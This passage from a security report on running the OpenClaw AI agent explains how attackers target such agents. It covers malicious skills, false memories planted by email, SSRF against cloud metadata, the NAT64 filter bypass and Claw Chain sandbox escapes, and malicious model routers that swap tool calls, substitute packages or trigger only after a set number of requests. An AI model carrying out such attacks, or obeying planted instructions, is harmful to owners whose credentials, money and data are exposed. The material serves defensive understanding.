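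In February, ClawHub began sending every published skill to VirusTotal, which checks it for known malware and uses a language model to examine what it does (The Hacker News, 2026). ClawHub approves skills judged harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans active skills daily. OpenClaw cautioned that a skill could contain ordinary-language instructions for the agent to do something harmful without triggering a virus signature.

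Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May. Two used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc to install infostealers on Macs. A third hid its malware in a file with 22 megabytes of filler, which made the file too large for many scanners. Another security company had disclosed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

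The other two used the agent's authority to make money for their publishers. One instructed the agent to recommend financial products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet so the operator could buy a new token cheaply before its public launch. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

On 1 June, ClawHub added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions and for differences between what a skill claims to do and what it does. An OpenAI model now evaluates SkillSpector's findings alongside those of VirusTotal and a scan for dangerous code. OpenClaw published results for the latest versions of 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged 49% of them and VirusTotal 8%, but only 468 skills were flagged by all three scanners.

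The final verdict was malicious for 206 skills and suspicious for 25,504, or 38% of the total. Users who see warnings on more than a third of skills may learn to ignore them. SkillSpector flagged 14 of the 206 malicious skills, compared with VirusTotal's 150, so the new scanner doesn't replace the older one.

Many warnings are false alarms. In one month in spring 2026, the maintainers closed more than 700 moderation issues, and OpenClaw says around 460 of these were appeals from authors whose skills the system had wrongly marked as suspicious. This figure shows how much manual work the warnings create, but it doesn't give an error rate because it leaves out authors who never appealed.

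An add-on can also become malicious after it passes a check. The financial-products skill downloaded its recommendations each time it ran, so its publisher could change them without changing the skill. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had copied AI skills and later added code that stole credentials, though the report wasn't specific to OpenClaw.

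In September, attackers put credential-stealing malware into a genuine OpenClaw memory plugin. According to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), the malware could run when the gateway started or when the agent retrieved a memory. It worked on Linux, so it could directly infect a typical rented server.

### Instructions that outlast the conversation

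An attacker's instructions can remain after the owner deletes the email or ends the chat. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and notes that an attacker can plant an instruction in one part of the system and the agent can act on it later in another.

Suppose the stranger posing as the owner's sister also asks the agent to remember her "new" email address, and the agent saves it in its memory file. The gateway may then include the address in later conversations. A month later, the owner asks the agent to send the sister the house alarm code, and the agent sends it to the stranger.

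The owner's request is genuine, so sender rules wouldn't stop it. A limit on first-time recipients might not help either, because the agent has already written to that address. The owner would have to notice the wrong address in the memory file or in the message before approving it.

An instruction in a skill file can last in the same way. If a skill file changes during a conversation, OpenClaw can start using the new version on the agent's next turn. If an email gets the agent to edit a skill it uses every day, the new instructions could affect many unrelated tasks. OpenClaw therefore advises owners to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can change them.

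Scheduled jobs can keep running after the add-on that created them is removed. Unit 42 describes early "auto-updater" skills that installed malware and set up a scheduled job to maintain contact with the attackers, and the job kept running after the skill was deleted.

OpenClaw did fairly well in the 205-case evaluation's persistence tests, which included adding a login key to the server. It completed only one of the 20 harmful tasks with each model, while QClaw completed five. These tests mostly used direct commands, so they don't show how often an email could plant a false memory.

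Evidence for the defences is also incomplete. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source proposed a particular safeguard against a particular attack, but the safeguard had been tested directly in only 278 of them.

### Limiting what the agent can change

An owner can make it harder for an attacker to cause lasting changes by removing the tools the agent would need to make them. OpenClaw's May 2026 guidance includes a restrictive starting configuration that blocks automation, file access and commands, and stops the agent from starting other sessions. With these limits, an agent that followed instructions in an email couldn't use its ordinary tools to schedule a job or rewrite a skill.

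It also couldn't do much of the work people install OpenClaw for, such as running the mail program to find the iPad receipt. OpenClaw suggests restoring tools selectively for agents the owner trusts. An owner could let one agent read unfamiliar email without access to private files, and give that access to another agent that takes orders only from the owner.

Dividing the work between two agents isn't enough. Varonis's test agent had one part for reading mail and another for carrying out actions, but the first could pass the stranger's request to the second. Varonis recommends limiting the data available for a task according to who or what started it, so that an outside email can't trigger a search of private records.

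OpenClaw's configuration tool can't change the approval rules, but an agent that can run commands under the gateway's account may be able to edit the configuration file directly. The sandbox or separate account that keeps keys from the agent also prevents such edits, as long as that sandbox or account has no write access to OpenClaw's folder.

Memory is harder to lock because the agent has to write to it to remember anything. The owner can make the files with the agent's rules read-only and leave only its memory writable. Varonis recommends version control, which records each change, for the file that holds the agent's instructions. An owner who also uses it for memory can find the stranger's address and restore the earlier version, but only if they check the changes.

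## What continuous operation on a cloud server adds

Checking an agent's memory, approving its requests and installing its updates all take the owner's attention, but an agent on a rented server runs day and night on a machine the owner rarely looks at. Unlike a home computer, the server can also have an internal address that provides credentials for the owner's cloud account.

### A rented server compared with a home computer

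According to Penligent, Microsoft considers OpenClaw "not appropriate" for a standard personal or enterprise workstation. The table compares a rented server with a home computer that the owner also uses for other things.

| Threat | Safer place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious email gets the agent to search the disk | Server | The owner's photographs and browser passwords are elsewhere |
| The agent attacks nearby devices | Server | It can't reach the home router, printer or shared drives, unless the owner connects the networks |
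| A stranger connects to the gateway | Home | The home router normally blocks incoming connections |
| A malicious web page attacks the gateway through the owner's browser | Server | The browser runs on another machine, though an open SSH tunnel removes this advantage |
| A burglar takes the machine | Server | It is in a guarded building |
| Someone misuses the hosting account or works for the provider | Home | No outside company controls the machine |
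| An attacker steals the server's cloud credentials | Home | A home computer has no cloud metadata service |
| A task goes wrong overnight | Neither | The owner is asleep in both cases |

The public address matters less if the owner keeps the gateway on loopback and connects through a VPN. A server set up this way is probably safer than an everyday laptop. A spare computer at home, on a guest network that can't reach the family's other devices, offers much of the same isolation without relying on a hosting company.

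The hosting company controls the hardware, so an employee with enough access could copy the server's disk or memory. An attacker could also break into the owner's hosting account. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, rents out Lightsail servers with OpenClaw already installed. Anyone logged in to the owner's AWS account can open a terminal on the server from the AWS website, and the terminal's welcome message displays the gateway token, according to AWS's *Get started with OpenClaw on Lightsail*. That person can therefore take over the agent, so the account needs a strong password and a second login step.

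Hosting companies also offer snapshots, which are copies of the server's whole disk. AWS's *Amazon Lightsail now offers OpenClaw, a private self-hosted AI assistant* (2026) advertises automatic snapshots that back up the configuration "continuously". According to the setup guide, though, Lightsail takes one snapshot a day and keeps the last seven, and only after the owner turns the feature on.

Each snapshot contains the agent's keys and transcripts. A key the owner deletes from the server can remain in the daily snapshots for another week, and in manual ones until the owner deletes them. Restoring a snapshot can also bring back a flaw the owner had patched or a false memory the owner had removed.

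### The cloud metadata service

Programs on a cloud server often need access to the owner's other cloud services, such as file storage or hosted models. On AWS, the owner can attach a role, which is a named set of permissions, to the server instead of saving a permanent key on it. Programs on the server then get temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service.

The metadata service is an internal web address, 169.254.169.254, that also provides information about the server, its network and its storage. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that only software on the server can reach it. The original version required no password, so any program on the server could collect the credentials.

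This becomes dangerous when a program fetches addresses that outsiders choose. Suppose a stranger emails the agent a link and asks for a summary of the page. If the link leads to the metadata service, the request comes from the server itself, so the service answers it. The agent might then include the credentials in its reply. Security researchers call this attack server-side request forgery (SSRF).

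AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* warns customers that services making web requests on their behalf, such as proxies and page validators, could expose their credentials. An agent that browses the web also makes such requests. The damage from stolen credentials depends on what the server's role permits. A thief might only be able to use models at the owner's expense, or might be able to read stored files and delete servers.

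### The NAT64 bypass of September 2026

OpenClaw has a filter that is meant to stop the agent from fetching internal addresses. On 12 September 2026, the researcher Anurag Mewar published a way around it using NAT64, a method for connecting the internet's two addressing systems.

A machine that has only an IPv6 address can't contact an IPv4 server directly. With NAT64, it puts the server's 32-bit IPv4 address inside a 128-bit IPv6 address, and a translator extracts the IPv4 address and forwards the request there. A filter that checks the IPv6 address but not the IPv4 address inside it can approve a request that the translator then sends to an internal address.

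ClawBeat's *How I Tricked OpenClaw Into Attacking Its Own Network* (2026), a summary of Mewar's article, attributes the bypass to a "misread pair of bytes". This suggests that OpenClaw tried to extract the inner address but misread it. The resulting address looked public but led into the range containing the metadata service. The summary doesn't list affected versions or report that Mewar obtained any credentials.

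Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat interface, had a similar flaw. According to Miggo's *CVE-2026-70485*, the attacker needed a user account, and the server's network needed a NAT64 translator, without which the request could not reach the internal service. If the attack worked, Open WebUI returned the service's response to the attacker, which could include role credentials. The fix extracts the inner IPv4 address before deciding whether to allow the request.

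The OpenClaw bypass probably also needed a translator, so many rented servers would not have been at risk. But OpenClaw's filter had failed before. OSV's *CVE-2026-26324* (2026) reports that before version 2026.2.14, requests using another way of writing IPv4 addresses in IPv6 form could reach loopback and the metadata service. OSV's *GHSA-8cp7-rp8r-mg77* (2026) covers a third format that the filter missed. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-41361 Detail* adds four special IPv6 ranges that OpenClaw did not block until version 2026.3.28.

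Some attacks didn't need an unusual address. Corgea's *OpenClaw* reports that, until version 2026.4.14, OpenClaw's browser tool could open private-network addresses by default, including those of metadata services.

### Protecting the server's cloud credentials

An agent that only handles email and chat can usually run on a server with no cloud role attached, so the metadata service has no role credentials for an attacker to steal. The service may still reveal other information, such as a password the owner left in a setup script.

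The setup script for AWS's OpenClaw server normally creates a role that can use models on Bedrock, Amazon's model service, and subscribe to third-party models through AWS Marketplace. An owner could avoid the role by using another provider's API key, but that would put a long-lived key on the server, so a role limited to Bedrock may be the better choice. AWS needs the Marketplace permissions only to enable a third-party model for the first time, so the owner can remove them afterwards.

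AWS's newer metadata service, IMDSv2, requires a program to get a session token with a PUT request and include it in later requests. Opening an ordinary link doesn't send a PUT request, so a tool that can only open links can't get a token. AWS found that this method protects against the "vast majority" of SSRF flaws it analysed.

When AWS introduced version 2 of its Instance Metadata Service (IMDSv2) in 2019, it left IMDSv1 available. In *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1*, AWS later advised customers to turn IMDSv1 off. Owners should check whether IMDSv1 is disabled, because IMDSv2 offers little protection while IMDSv1 remains enabled.

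IMDSv2 also limits how far the reply containing the session token can travel. The default limit of one network hop keeps the reply on the server, and usually out of Docker containers, which add a hop. Amazon Linux 2023, Amazon's server operating system, requires IMDSv2 but raises the limit to two so containers can use it, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*. If the agent's sandbox is a container, the owner can lower the limit to one, provided nothing else in a container needs the role.

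None of this stops an agent that can run commands on the server itself. To restore an OpenClaw snapshot, the owner follows AWS's instructions to request a session token and read the metadata from the command line. An agent following instructions in a malicious email could do the same.

A firewall on the server can block the metadata address for the account that runs the agent's commands but leave it open to the gateway's account. A web-fetching tool that runs inside the gateway can still reach the address, so the owner still needs IMDSv2.

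The rules must also cover IPv6. AWS's metadata service has its own IPv6 address, and a rule against 169.254.169.254 doesn't match a NAT64 request, because the server's firewall checks only the outer IPv6 address. An owner who doesn't need NAT64 can also block the NAT64 address ranges.

### Claw Chain: four ways around OpenClaw's limits

In April 2026, Cyera reported four flaws in OpenClaw, which it named Claw Chain, that could expose secrets or let an attacker get past the sandbox. OpenClaw fixed all four in version 2026.4.22, according to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*.

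SecurityWeek's *‘Claw Chain’ OpenClaw Flaws Allow Sandbox Escape, Backdoor Delivery* notes that the attacker first had to run code inside the sandbox. They could do this with a malicious plugin or an email that persuaded the agent to run a command. Finding a gateway online was therefore not enough to start the attack. Cyera's announcement emphasised the number of publicly visible OpenClaw servers, but that number doesn't measure exposure to Claw Chain, since a malicious email can also reach an agent behind a closed gateway.

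Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* explains the most severe flaw, which Cyera rated 9.6 out of 10. When the agent saved a file, OpenClaw first checked that the file's location was inside the sandbox's permitted folder, then wrote the file. Between the two steps, an attacker's code could replace that location with a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points somewhere else. If the link pointed to the gateway's configuration, OpenClaw would write the attacker's text there.

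**Reading outside the boundary.** OpenClaw had the same gap when it read files. After OpenClaw checked a file, an attacker could replace it with a link to a credential file outside the sandbox and get its contents. OpenClaw now reads the same file it checked, so a later swap has no effect.

Both file flaws were in OpenClaw's code for OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software. They probably didn't affect owners who used the Docker sandbox. However, the Docker sandbox had its own escape flaw, which OpenClaw fixed in January, according to Techzine.

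**Secrets expanded by the shell.** Owners can restrict an agent to a list of approved commands. OpenClaw checked the text of each command before passing it to the shell, the program that interprets commands. In some multi-line commands, the shell replaces the name of an environment variable with its value. A command could therefore pass the check containing only the name of the variable that held a key, then print the key when it ran. To exploit this flaw, an attacker needed only to influence the commands the agent wrote.

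OpenClaw starts some helper programs that connect back to it over loopback. Each helper had a valid token, but it also sent a label indicating whether it was acting for the owner. OpenClaw checked the token but not the label, so an attacker who controlled a helper could falsely claim to act for the owner and gain control of the gateway's settings, scheduled jobs and nodes. OpenClaw now relies on tokens that it issues itself.

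An attacker inside the sandbox could use the two file flaws and the ownership flaw independently, so fixing one would not have stopped the attacker from using the others. Cyera doesn't report any attacks on real users, but it advises owners to replace every credential that OpenClaw's processes could reach.

The sandbox's network limits also failed. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.6.6 Network Policy Bypass via exec-server* describes a flaw that let less-trusted programs use the sandbox's command server to reach internal addresses the owner had blocked. A sandbox still makes an attack harder, but these failures are a good reason to keep valuable credentials off the server.

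### Slow updates

OpenClaw fixed CVE-2026-25253, the flaw that leaked gateway tokens, on 29 January 2026. The flaw was publicly disclosed on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, so owners had five days to update before the details were widely available. On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a large proportion of exposed gateways still ran outdated versions.

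OpenClaw published its fixes and advisories for Claw Chain on 23 April, about three weeks before Cyera's announcement. That gave owners more time, but it also helped attackers, because OpenClaw's code is public and they could use the fixes to locate the flaws.

Nebius' *OpenClaw security* points out that the owner of a self-hosted agent is responsible for its updates. An owner who talks to the agent only through Telegram may not open the control page for months, so may never see that an update is available. Automatic updates would shorten the delay but could also install a faulty release or a compromised plugin while the owner is asleep.

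### Preinstalled server images

In March 2026, AWS introduced an OpenClaw server image, a ready-made copy of an operating system and its programs, partly for people who found manual installation too difficult (InfoQ, 2026). For security, the image runs the agent's tools in a Docker sandbox, requires the owner to approve each browser over SSH and, in newer versions, replaces the gateway token daily.

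Owners have to pair the browser again after each replacement. AWS lets them turn off daily replacement, and many may do so for convenience.

An image also contains whichever version of OpenClaw was current when its maker built it. AWS's first image had version 2026.2.17. A server created from it and never updated lacks the Claw Chain fixes and most of the fixes to the address filter. The control page has an "Update" button, but it doesn't work on these servers because the page lacks administrator rights, so the owner has to log in over SSH and run a command to update OpenClaw.

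AWS's image seems to conflict with its own advice. AWS's *Introducing OpenClaw on Amazon Lightsail to run your autonomous private AI agents* recommends never exposing the gateway to the open internet. But in the setup guide, the owner opens the control page in a browser at an HTTPS address based on the server's public IP address. Strangers may therefore be able to load the login page too, unless the owner restricts access with a firewall.

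The guide also explains how to loosen the sandbox. AWS says that without this change, the agent works mainly as "a basic chatbot". The suggested settings run tools directly on the server and turn off approval prompts, which AWS warns significantly reduces isolation. An owner who follows these instructions removes two of the main barriers between a malicious email and the server's credentials.

### Loops that spend money overnight

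An agent can run up a bill without any attacker. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, quote a Reddit user whose agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about 2 million tokens (the fragments of text by which model providers measure usage) in six hours. Uncontrolled use of resources made up 3.5% of the weaknesses in the study, but the study counted public reports, so this figure doesn't measure how often such loops happen.

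The reported loop used about 5,600 tokens a minute. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, it would have cost $6 for the night. Other loops could cost much more, because the gateway sends the whole context with every request. An agent with a 100,000-token context that retried once a minute would use 36 million tokens in six hours, or $108 at the same price. A more expensive model or more frequent retries would cost more still.

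An agent stuck in a loop can also do harm that doesn't appear on the model bill, such as sending a customer the same message hundreds of times. A spending limit caps model costs, but the agent also needs limits on retries and how long a task can run. After a few failures, it should stop and message the owner instead of starting again at the next scheduled run.

The cost of renting the server is more predictable. Lightsail charges by the hour up to a fixed monthly maximum for each plan, but it bills separately for model use, snapshots and outgoing data above the plan's allowance.

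## What a third-party model router can read and change

Even on a well-protected server, the agent has to send its context to a model hosted elsewhere. Many owners send it through a model router, which decrypts each request before forwarding it to a provider. A malicious router can copy any secrets in the conversation. It can also replace the tool calls in the model's responses, so that the agent runs commands the model didn't generate.

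### Why people use routers

A router gives the owner one key and one bill for models from many companies. If a provider is down or the owner has reached a usage limit, the router can send the request elsewhere. Some routers charge less than the provider, and some serve regions where providers restrict direct access or don't accept local payment methods.

Router operators vary widely. Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service are cloud platforms whose customers have a contract with a large company. OpenRouter is an independent service that offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026). An owner can also run a private router with software such as LiteLLM.

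At the cheap end of the market, resellers on sites such as Taobao sell model access they have bought or pooled from other sources. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which calls these services "shadow APIs", found that most named no legal entity and took payment into an individual's account. An owner who loses money or data through such a seller may never learn the seller's identity.

### How a request passes through a router

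*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes what happens to each request:

1. The gateway opens an encrypted connection to the router and sends the context, along with a key that the router issued.
2. The router decrypts the request, checks the key, and chooses a provider and one of its own accounts there.
3. The router opens a second encrypted connection and sends the request to the provider with that account's credential.
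4. The provider's answer returns over the second connection. The router decrypts it, records how many tokens it used, and passes it to the gateway over the first.

The router has the whole exchange in plain text. It doesn't have to intercept traffic, because the owner entered its address in the agent's settings.

In the iPad example, the router would receive the whole context, including every email the search returned. It would not normally receive the email OAuth token or the WhatsApp login, which the agent's tools use directly from the server. But if the agent opens a file containing a key, the next request sends the key to the router.

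The gateway also can't check whether a response is genuine. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider uses cryptography to protect a response all the way from the model to the customer. An altered tool call therefore looks the same to the gateway as an original one.

### What OpenRouter stores

By default, OpenRouter doesn't store prompts or answers, but its current policy has several exceptions.

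| Data | Default | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Not stored | The owner can turn on logging, or let OpenRouter use the data in return for a 1% discount |
| Material flagged as possible child sexual abuse | May be kept for review and reporting | Applies even to requests with zero data retention |
| A small sample of prompts | Sorted into categories for usage statistics | The stored category isn't linked to the account unless the owner has opted in to data use |
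| Token counts, response times and similar records | Stored for every request | The owner can't have activity logs deleted |

The model providers have their own policies, but an owner can turn on zero data retention (ZDR), which limits requests to providers that don't routinely store them after processing. By default, ZDR on ordinary accounts still allows what OpenRouter calls "Safety Retention", which lets a company keep any request to prevent abuse, but not to train models. Since 18 October 2026, Google has required Safety Retention for the models it serves through its Vertex platform, and may keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days. To exclude such services, an owner has to select "ZDR only", though that setting doesn't cover plugins such as web search.

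From July to November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Dragos*). Each prompt contained bait, such as a password or AWS key that existed nowhere else, so if someone later used the bait, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read. They found that attackers had broken into at least three model providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. They also found that middlemen had read prompts and passed them on to other companies, sometimes despite a ZDR flag.

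OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models), some only as a precaution. It also reports that OpenRouter notified all potentially affected customers and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), so owners could not check their own records for them. ZDR only controls which providers an honest router uses, so it can't stop an intruder at one of them from reading a prompt during processing.

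### OpenRouter keys

An OpenRouter key can have a credit limit, and OpenRouter rejects requests once the key reaches it. A key that OpenRouter creates during sign-up has a $100 limit and expires after 180 days, but owners can create others with no limit. OpenRouter recommends setting a limit on every key. It works with GitHub to find keys that people have published by mistake and emails the owner if it finds one, but the owner has to delete the key.

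OpenRouter normally pays providers through its own accounts, as *CacheProbe* (2026) explains, so the owner doesn't need a key from each provider. Owners can instead give OpenRouter their own provider keys. OpenRouter's *BYOK* says that it encrypts these keys, but it has to decrypt them to make requests. If someone stole one from OpenRouter, the owner would have to revoke it at the provider. If the owner's key fails, OpenRouter by default sends the request through its own accounts, where the privacy terms the owner agreed with the provider may not apply.

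### How a malicious router attacks an agent

Liu and colleagues describe two basic attacks: changing tool calls and copying secrets. They also describe two ways to make a changed tool call harder to catch.

Suppose the model answers the iPad request with a command that searches the mailbox. A malicious router can replace it with a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The new tool call has the right name and format, so it passes OpenClaw's check of its arguments. Even a model that resists every prompt injection would give no protection against this attack, because the router changes the answer after the model has finished.

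The router also receives the output of the command it planted, because the gateway sends that output back to the model. The router could have the agent open the file that contains the WhatsApp login, then copy the login from the next request. A firewall that limits which websites the agent's commands can contact would not stop this, because the data leaves over the connection the agent uses to reach its model.

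A router can copy secrets without changing the traffic, by searching requests and answers for text that looks like a key or password and saving what it finds. The owner sees a normal conversation and may learn of the theft only when someone uses the key or password.

A router can also change which software an agent installs. Programmers publish reusable packages in public libraries, and an agent may install one to finish a task. The router can replace the package's name with a very similar one that the attacker has registered in the same library. The download comes from a trusted website, so a rule that checks only the website allows it. The malicious package can stay on the server after the owner switches to another router.

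A router can work normally until something triggers the attack, such as a certain number of requests, a time of day or a sign that the agent runs commands without asking. An owner who tries the router for an afternoon may see nothing unusual.

### The test of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers through Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify. They collected 400 free ones from public online communities.

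According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), which is based on the full paper, the researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent in a sandbox. They gave the agent tasks that involved running commands, installing packages and handling files. The sandbox carried out every tool call that came back, while the researchers recorded network connections, file changes and unusual processes. A separate AI agent then classified the suspicious cases as harmless, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

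The researchers counted a router as altering tool calls only if it inserted an attacker-controlled command or package. They also sent canary credentials through the routers, including AWS keys and the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of Ethereum. They counted an AWS key only if someone later used it.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
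| Waited for a trigger before doing so | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of an AWS canary credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the test wallet | 0 | 1 |

Two of the eight free routers that altered tool calls did so only under certain conditions. One started only after 50 requests. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes makes at least 48 requests a day, so it would pass that threshold on its second day even if the owner never wrote to it. The other router attacked only agents running on auto-approval and working on projects written in Rust or Go. The wallet held less than $50.

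Fu and colleagues later wrote that 18 of the routers abused credentials. That total adds the router that emptied the wallet to the 17 that led to use of an AWS key, so it is correct only if the wallet router wasn't also one of the 17. Between 18 and 27 of the 428 routers did at least one of the things in the table, depending on how much the groups overlap.

The true number could be higher. A canary key reveals a theft only when someone uses it, so the test would have missed a router that stored the keys without using them. It would also have missed a router whose trigger the researchers never set off.

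The results provide little evidence about whether paid routers are safer than free ones. One of the 28 paid routers altered tool calls (3.6%), compared with 2% of the free ones, but one case is too few for a comparison. None of the paid routers led to use of a canary. Even if paid routers did so as often as free ones, there would be about a 30% chance of finding no cases in a sample of 28.

The study sampled the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates. The study didn't test OpenRouter, the large cloud platforms or private company routers, so its percentages don't apply to them.

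### A test of 20 English-language routers

In November 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of 20 routers from a different part of the market, those with English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal. The researchers asked for code and setup instructions in two rounds, 11 to 18 days apart, and confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 responses.

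This result is compatible with the earlier one because Wu and colleagues sent separate requests that contained no secrets, and they never ran the commands that came back. A router that attacks only working agents, or that only copies credentials, could have passed their tests. For this reason, they warn against combining their rates with those from other studies.

In the study's first round, four routers returned tool calls even though the request had turned tools off. All 30 calls were for a dummy tool that did nothing, and 24 came from one router. The researchers couldn't determine whether the routers had added the calls or the models behind them had ignored the instruction. The problem didn't recur in the second round.

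Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. They may have added instructions to the owner's context or counted tokens differently. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of the five, and that router charged for the extra tokens.

Some routers also gave much worse answers than the model they advertised. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 5 was right every time through Anthropic's own service, but requests for the same model through one of the cheaper routers got correct answers only 41% of the time. That router may have substituted a weaker model, though altered instructions or settings could also explain the gap. Substitution could also affect a personal agent's security, since some models protect credentials better than others.

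### The leaked key and the decoy relays

An honest router can still expose its customers if it depends on a stolen key or an insecure supplier. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments to see how this happens.

The researchers first leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators share access. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at least one session contained several credentials. They couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone unconnected with routers had taken the key. Either way, the people in those sessions were sending their data through a stranger's account, probably without knowing it.

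In the second experiment, the researchers set up deliberately insecure relays, small routers that pass requests along. They put some on 20 web domains and others, with weak passwords, on 20 IP addresses. The relays received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, though much of this may have been routine scanning. Other operators then began sending their customers' requests through the relays, so these decoys, unlike Pillar's decoy gateway, received real users' work.

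Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the relays handled about 2 billion tokens. The traffic contained 99 credentials and came from 440 Codex sessions across 398 projects or machines. In every session, whoever controlled the relay could have inserted a command. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was on auto-approval and would have run the command without asking anyone. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers.

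The 91% figure covers only Codex users whose requests reached an insecure relay, so it isn't an estimate for OpenClaw owners. But an owner who kept OpenClaw's default auto-approval would have been just as exposed.

### Chains of routers

The decoys could receive this traffic because routers often buy access from other routers. Liu and colleagues give the example of a developer who buys from a Taobao reseller. The reseller uses an aggregator, the aggregator uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter sends the request to the company that runs the model. All four can read and change the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller and can't see the others.

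The risk could grow with each router a request passes through. Nine of the 428 routers, or 2.1%, altered tool calls. If a request passed through four routers, each with an independent 2.1% chance of altering tool calls, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.979⁴, or about 8%.

This is only an illustration, because the 2.1% comes from cheap and free routers that the researchers didn't choose at random. There is no reason to apply it to OpenRouter or to the company running the model. The hops also may not be independent, since several resellers can depend on the same aggregator, and a malicious aggregator would affect all of their customers at once.

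The calculation may also count some of the risk twice. The researchers tested each router from the outside, so an altered tool call could have come from any service behind it. If so, the 2.1% already covers whole chains rather than single hops. But the study would have missed routers with undiscovered triggers, so the real risk could be higher or lower than 8%.

### Whether agents block an altered tool call

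Liu and colleagues built a malicious router and connected four agents to it, including OpenClaw. None of the agents checked whether the answers were genuine. Altered commands reached the agents in a usable form every time, and substituted packages did so 99.6% of the time. The test didn't measure how many of these the agents would have run.

In July 2026, Fu and colleagues tested router tampering on four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode). They wrote 400 harmful tool calls, 100 each for running malicious code, adding bugs, stealing private data and installing malicious packages. They inserted each call into three real programming tasks, which gave 1,200 runs for every combination of settings. The router replayed recorded model answers and changed only one per run, so the researchers could attribute any difference to that change.

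In the tests, the router replaced the whole answer, added a harmful call to the end of it, rewrote the explanation to match the harmful call, or generated a new answer with the call blended in. The agents blocked none of the harmful calls.

The agents in that first test were on auto-approval, so the result isn't surprising. A second test used stricter settings, but the agents again blocked nothing. In planning mode, Claude Code is supposed to read files without changing them, but it enforces this through instructions to the model. Those instructions had no effect on a tool call the router had written. Some agents also had an AI reviewer check risky commands, but the review requests went through the same malicious router.

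An owner might not notice the attack by looking at the agent's work. Fu and colleagues repeated the test with four models behind Claude Code, and the task success rate fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. In most cases the agent fixed the bug and also ran the attacker's command.

Additional defences blocked only some of the harmful calls. A list of permitted websites and packages blocked between 31% and 44% of them. An AI reviewer that the agent contacted without going through the router blocked 64%, the best result.

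The study used only three programming tasks, ran each combination once and didn't include OpenClaw. It also left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves commands one at a time, so it doesn't show how many of the 400 calls an attentive owner would have refused. Many of them would have looked suspicious. In one run, the agent was fixing a bug in a code-checking tool when the router made it download and run a script from an unrelated website.

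## Ways to reduce trust in a model router

An owner can avoid third-party routers by connecting directly to a model provider, running a private router, or self-hosting the model. An owner who keeps using someone else's router can filter the tool calls it returns. Signed responses and routers that run in secure hardware would give stronger protection, but the provider or the router's operator would have to adopt them.

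### Connecting directly to the provider

If the agent connects directly to the model provider, no router can copy its requests or alter its tool calls. This is the simplest option for an agent that uses one company's models. The owner gives up the single bill and the automatic switch to another provider during an outage, and needs a separate key for each provider. Direct access isn't available in some regions.

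The provider still reads the whole context, and an intruder there can read it too. Given the break-ins the Dragos researchers found, connecting directly to a little-known provider isn't necessarily safer than using a well-run router.

An owner may also be using a router without having thought much about it. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* points out that adding one only requires changing the address where the agent sends its requests. It advises owners who need a router to choose one they have an outside reason to trust, such as a known team or an enforceable contract, but not marketplace reviews.

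### Running a private router

An owner can install router software on their own server so that no outside operator handles the traffic. The most widely used open-source program is LiteLLM, whose Docker image has had over 240 million downloads, according to Fu and colleagues. But a private router stores the keys for every provider in one place. The owner also becomes responsible for the router's security, and LiteLLM had serious problems in 2026.

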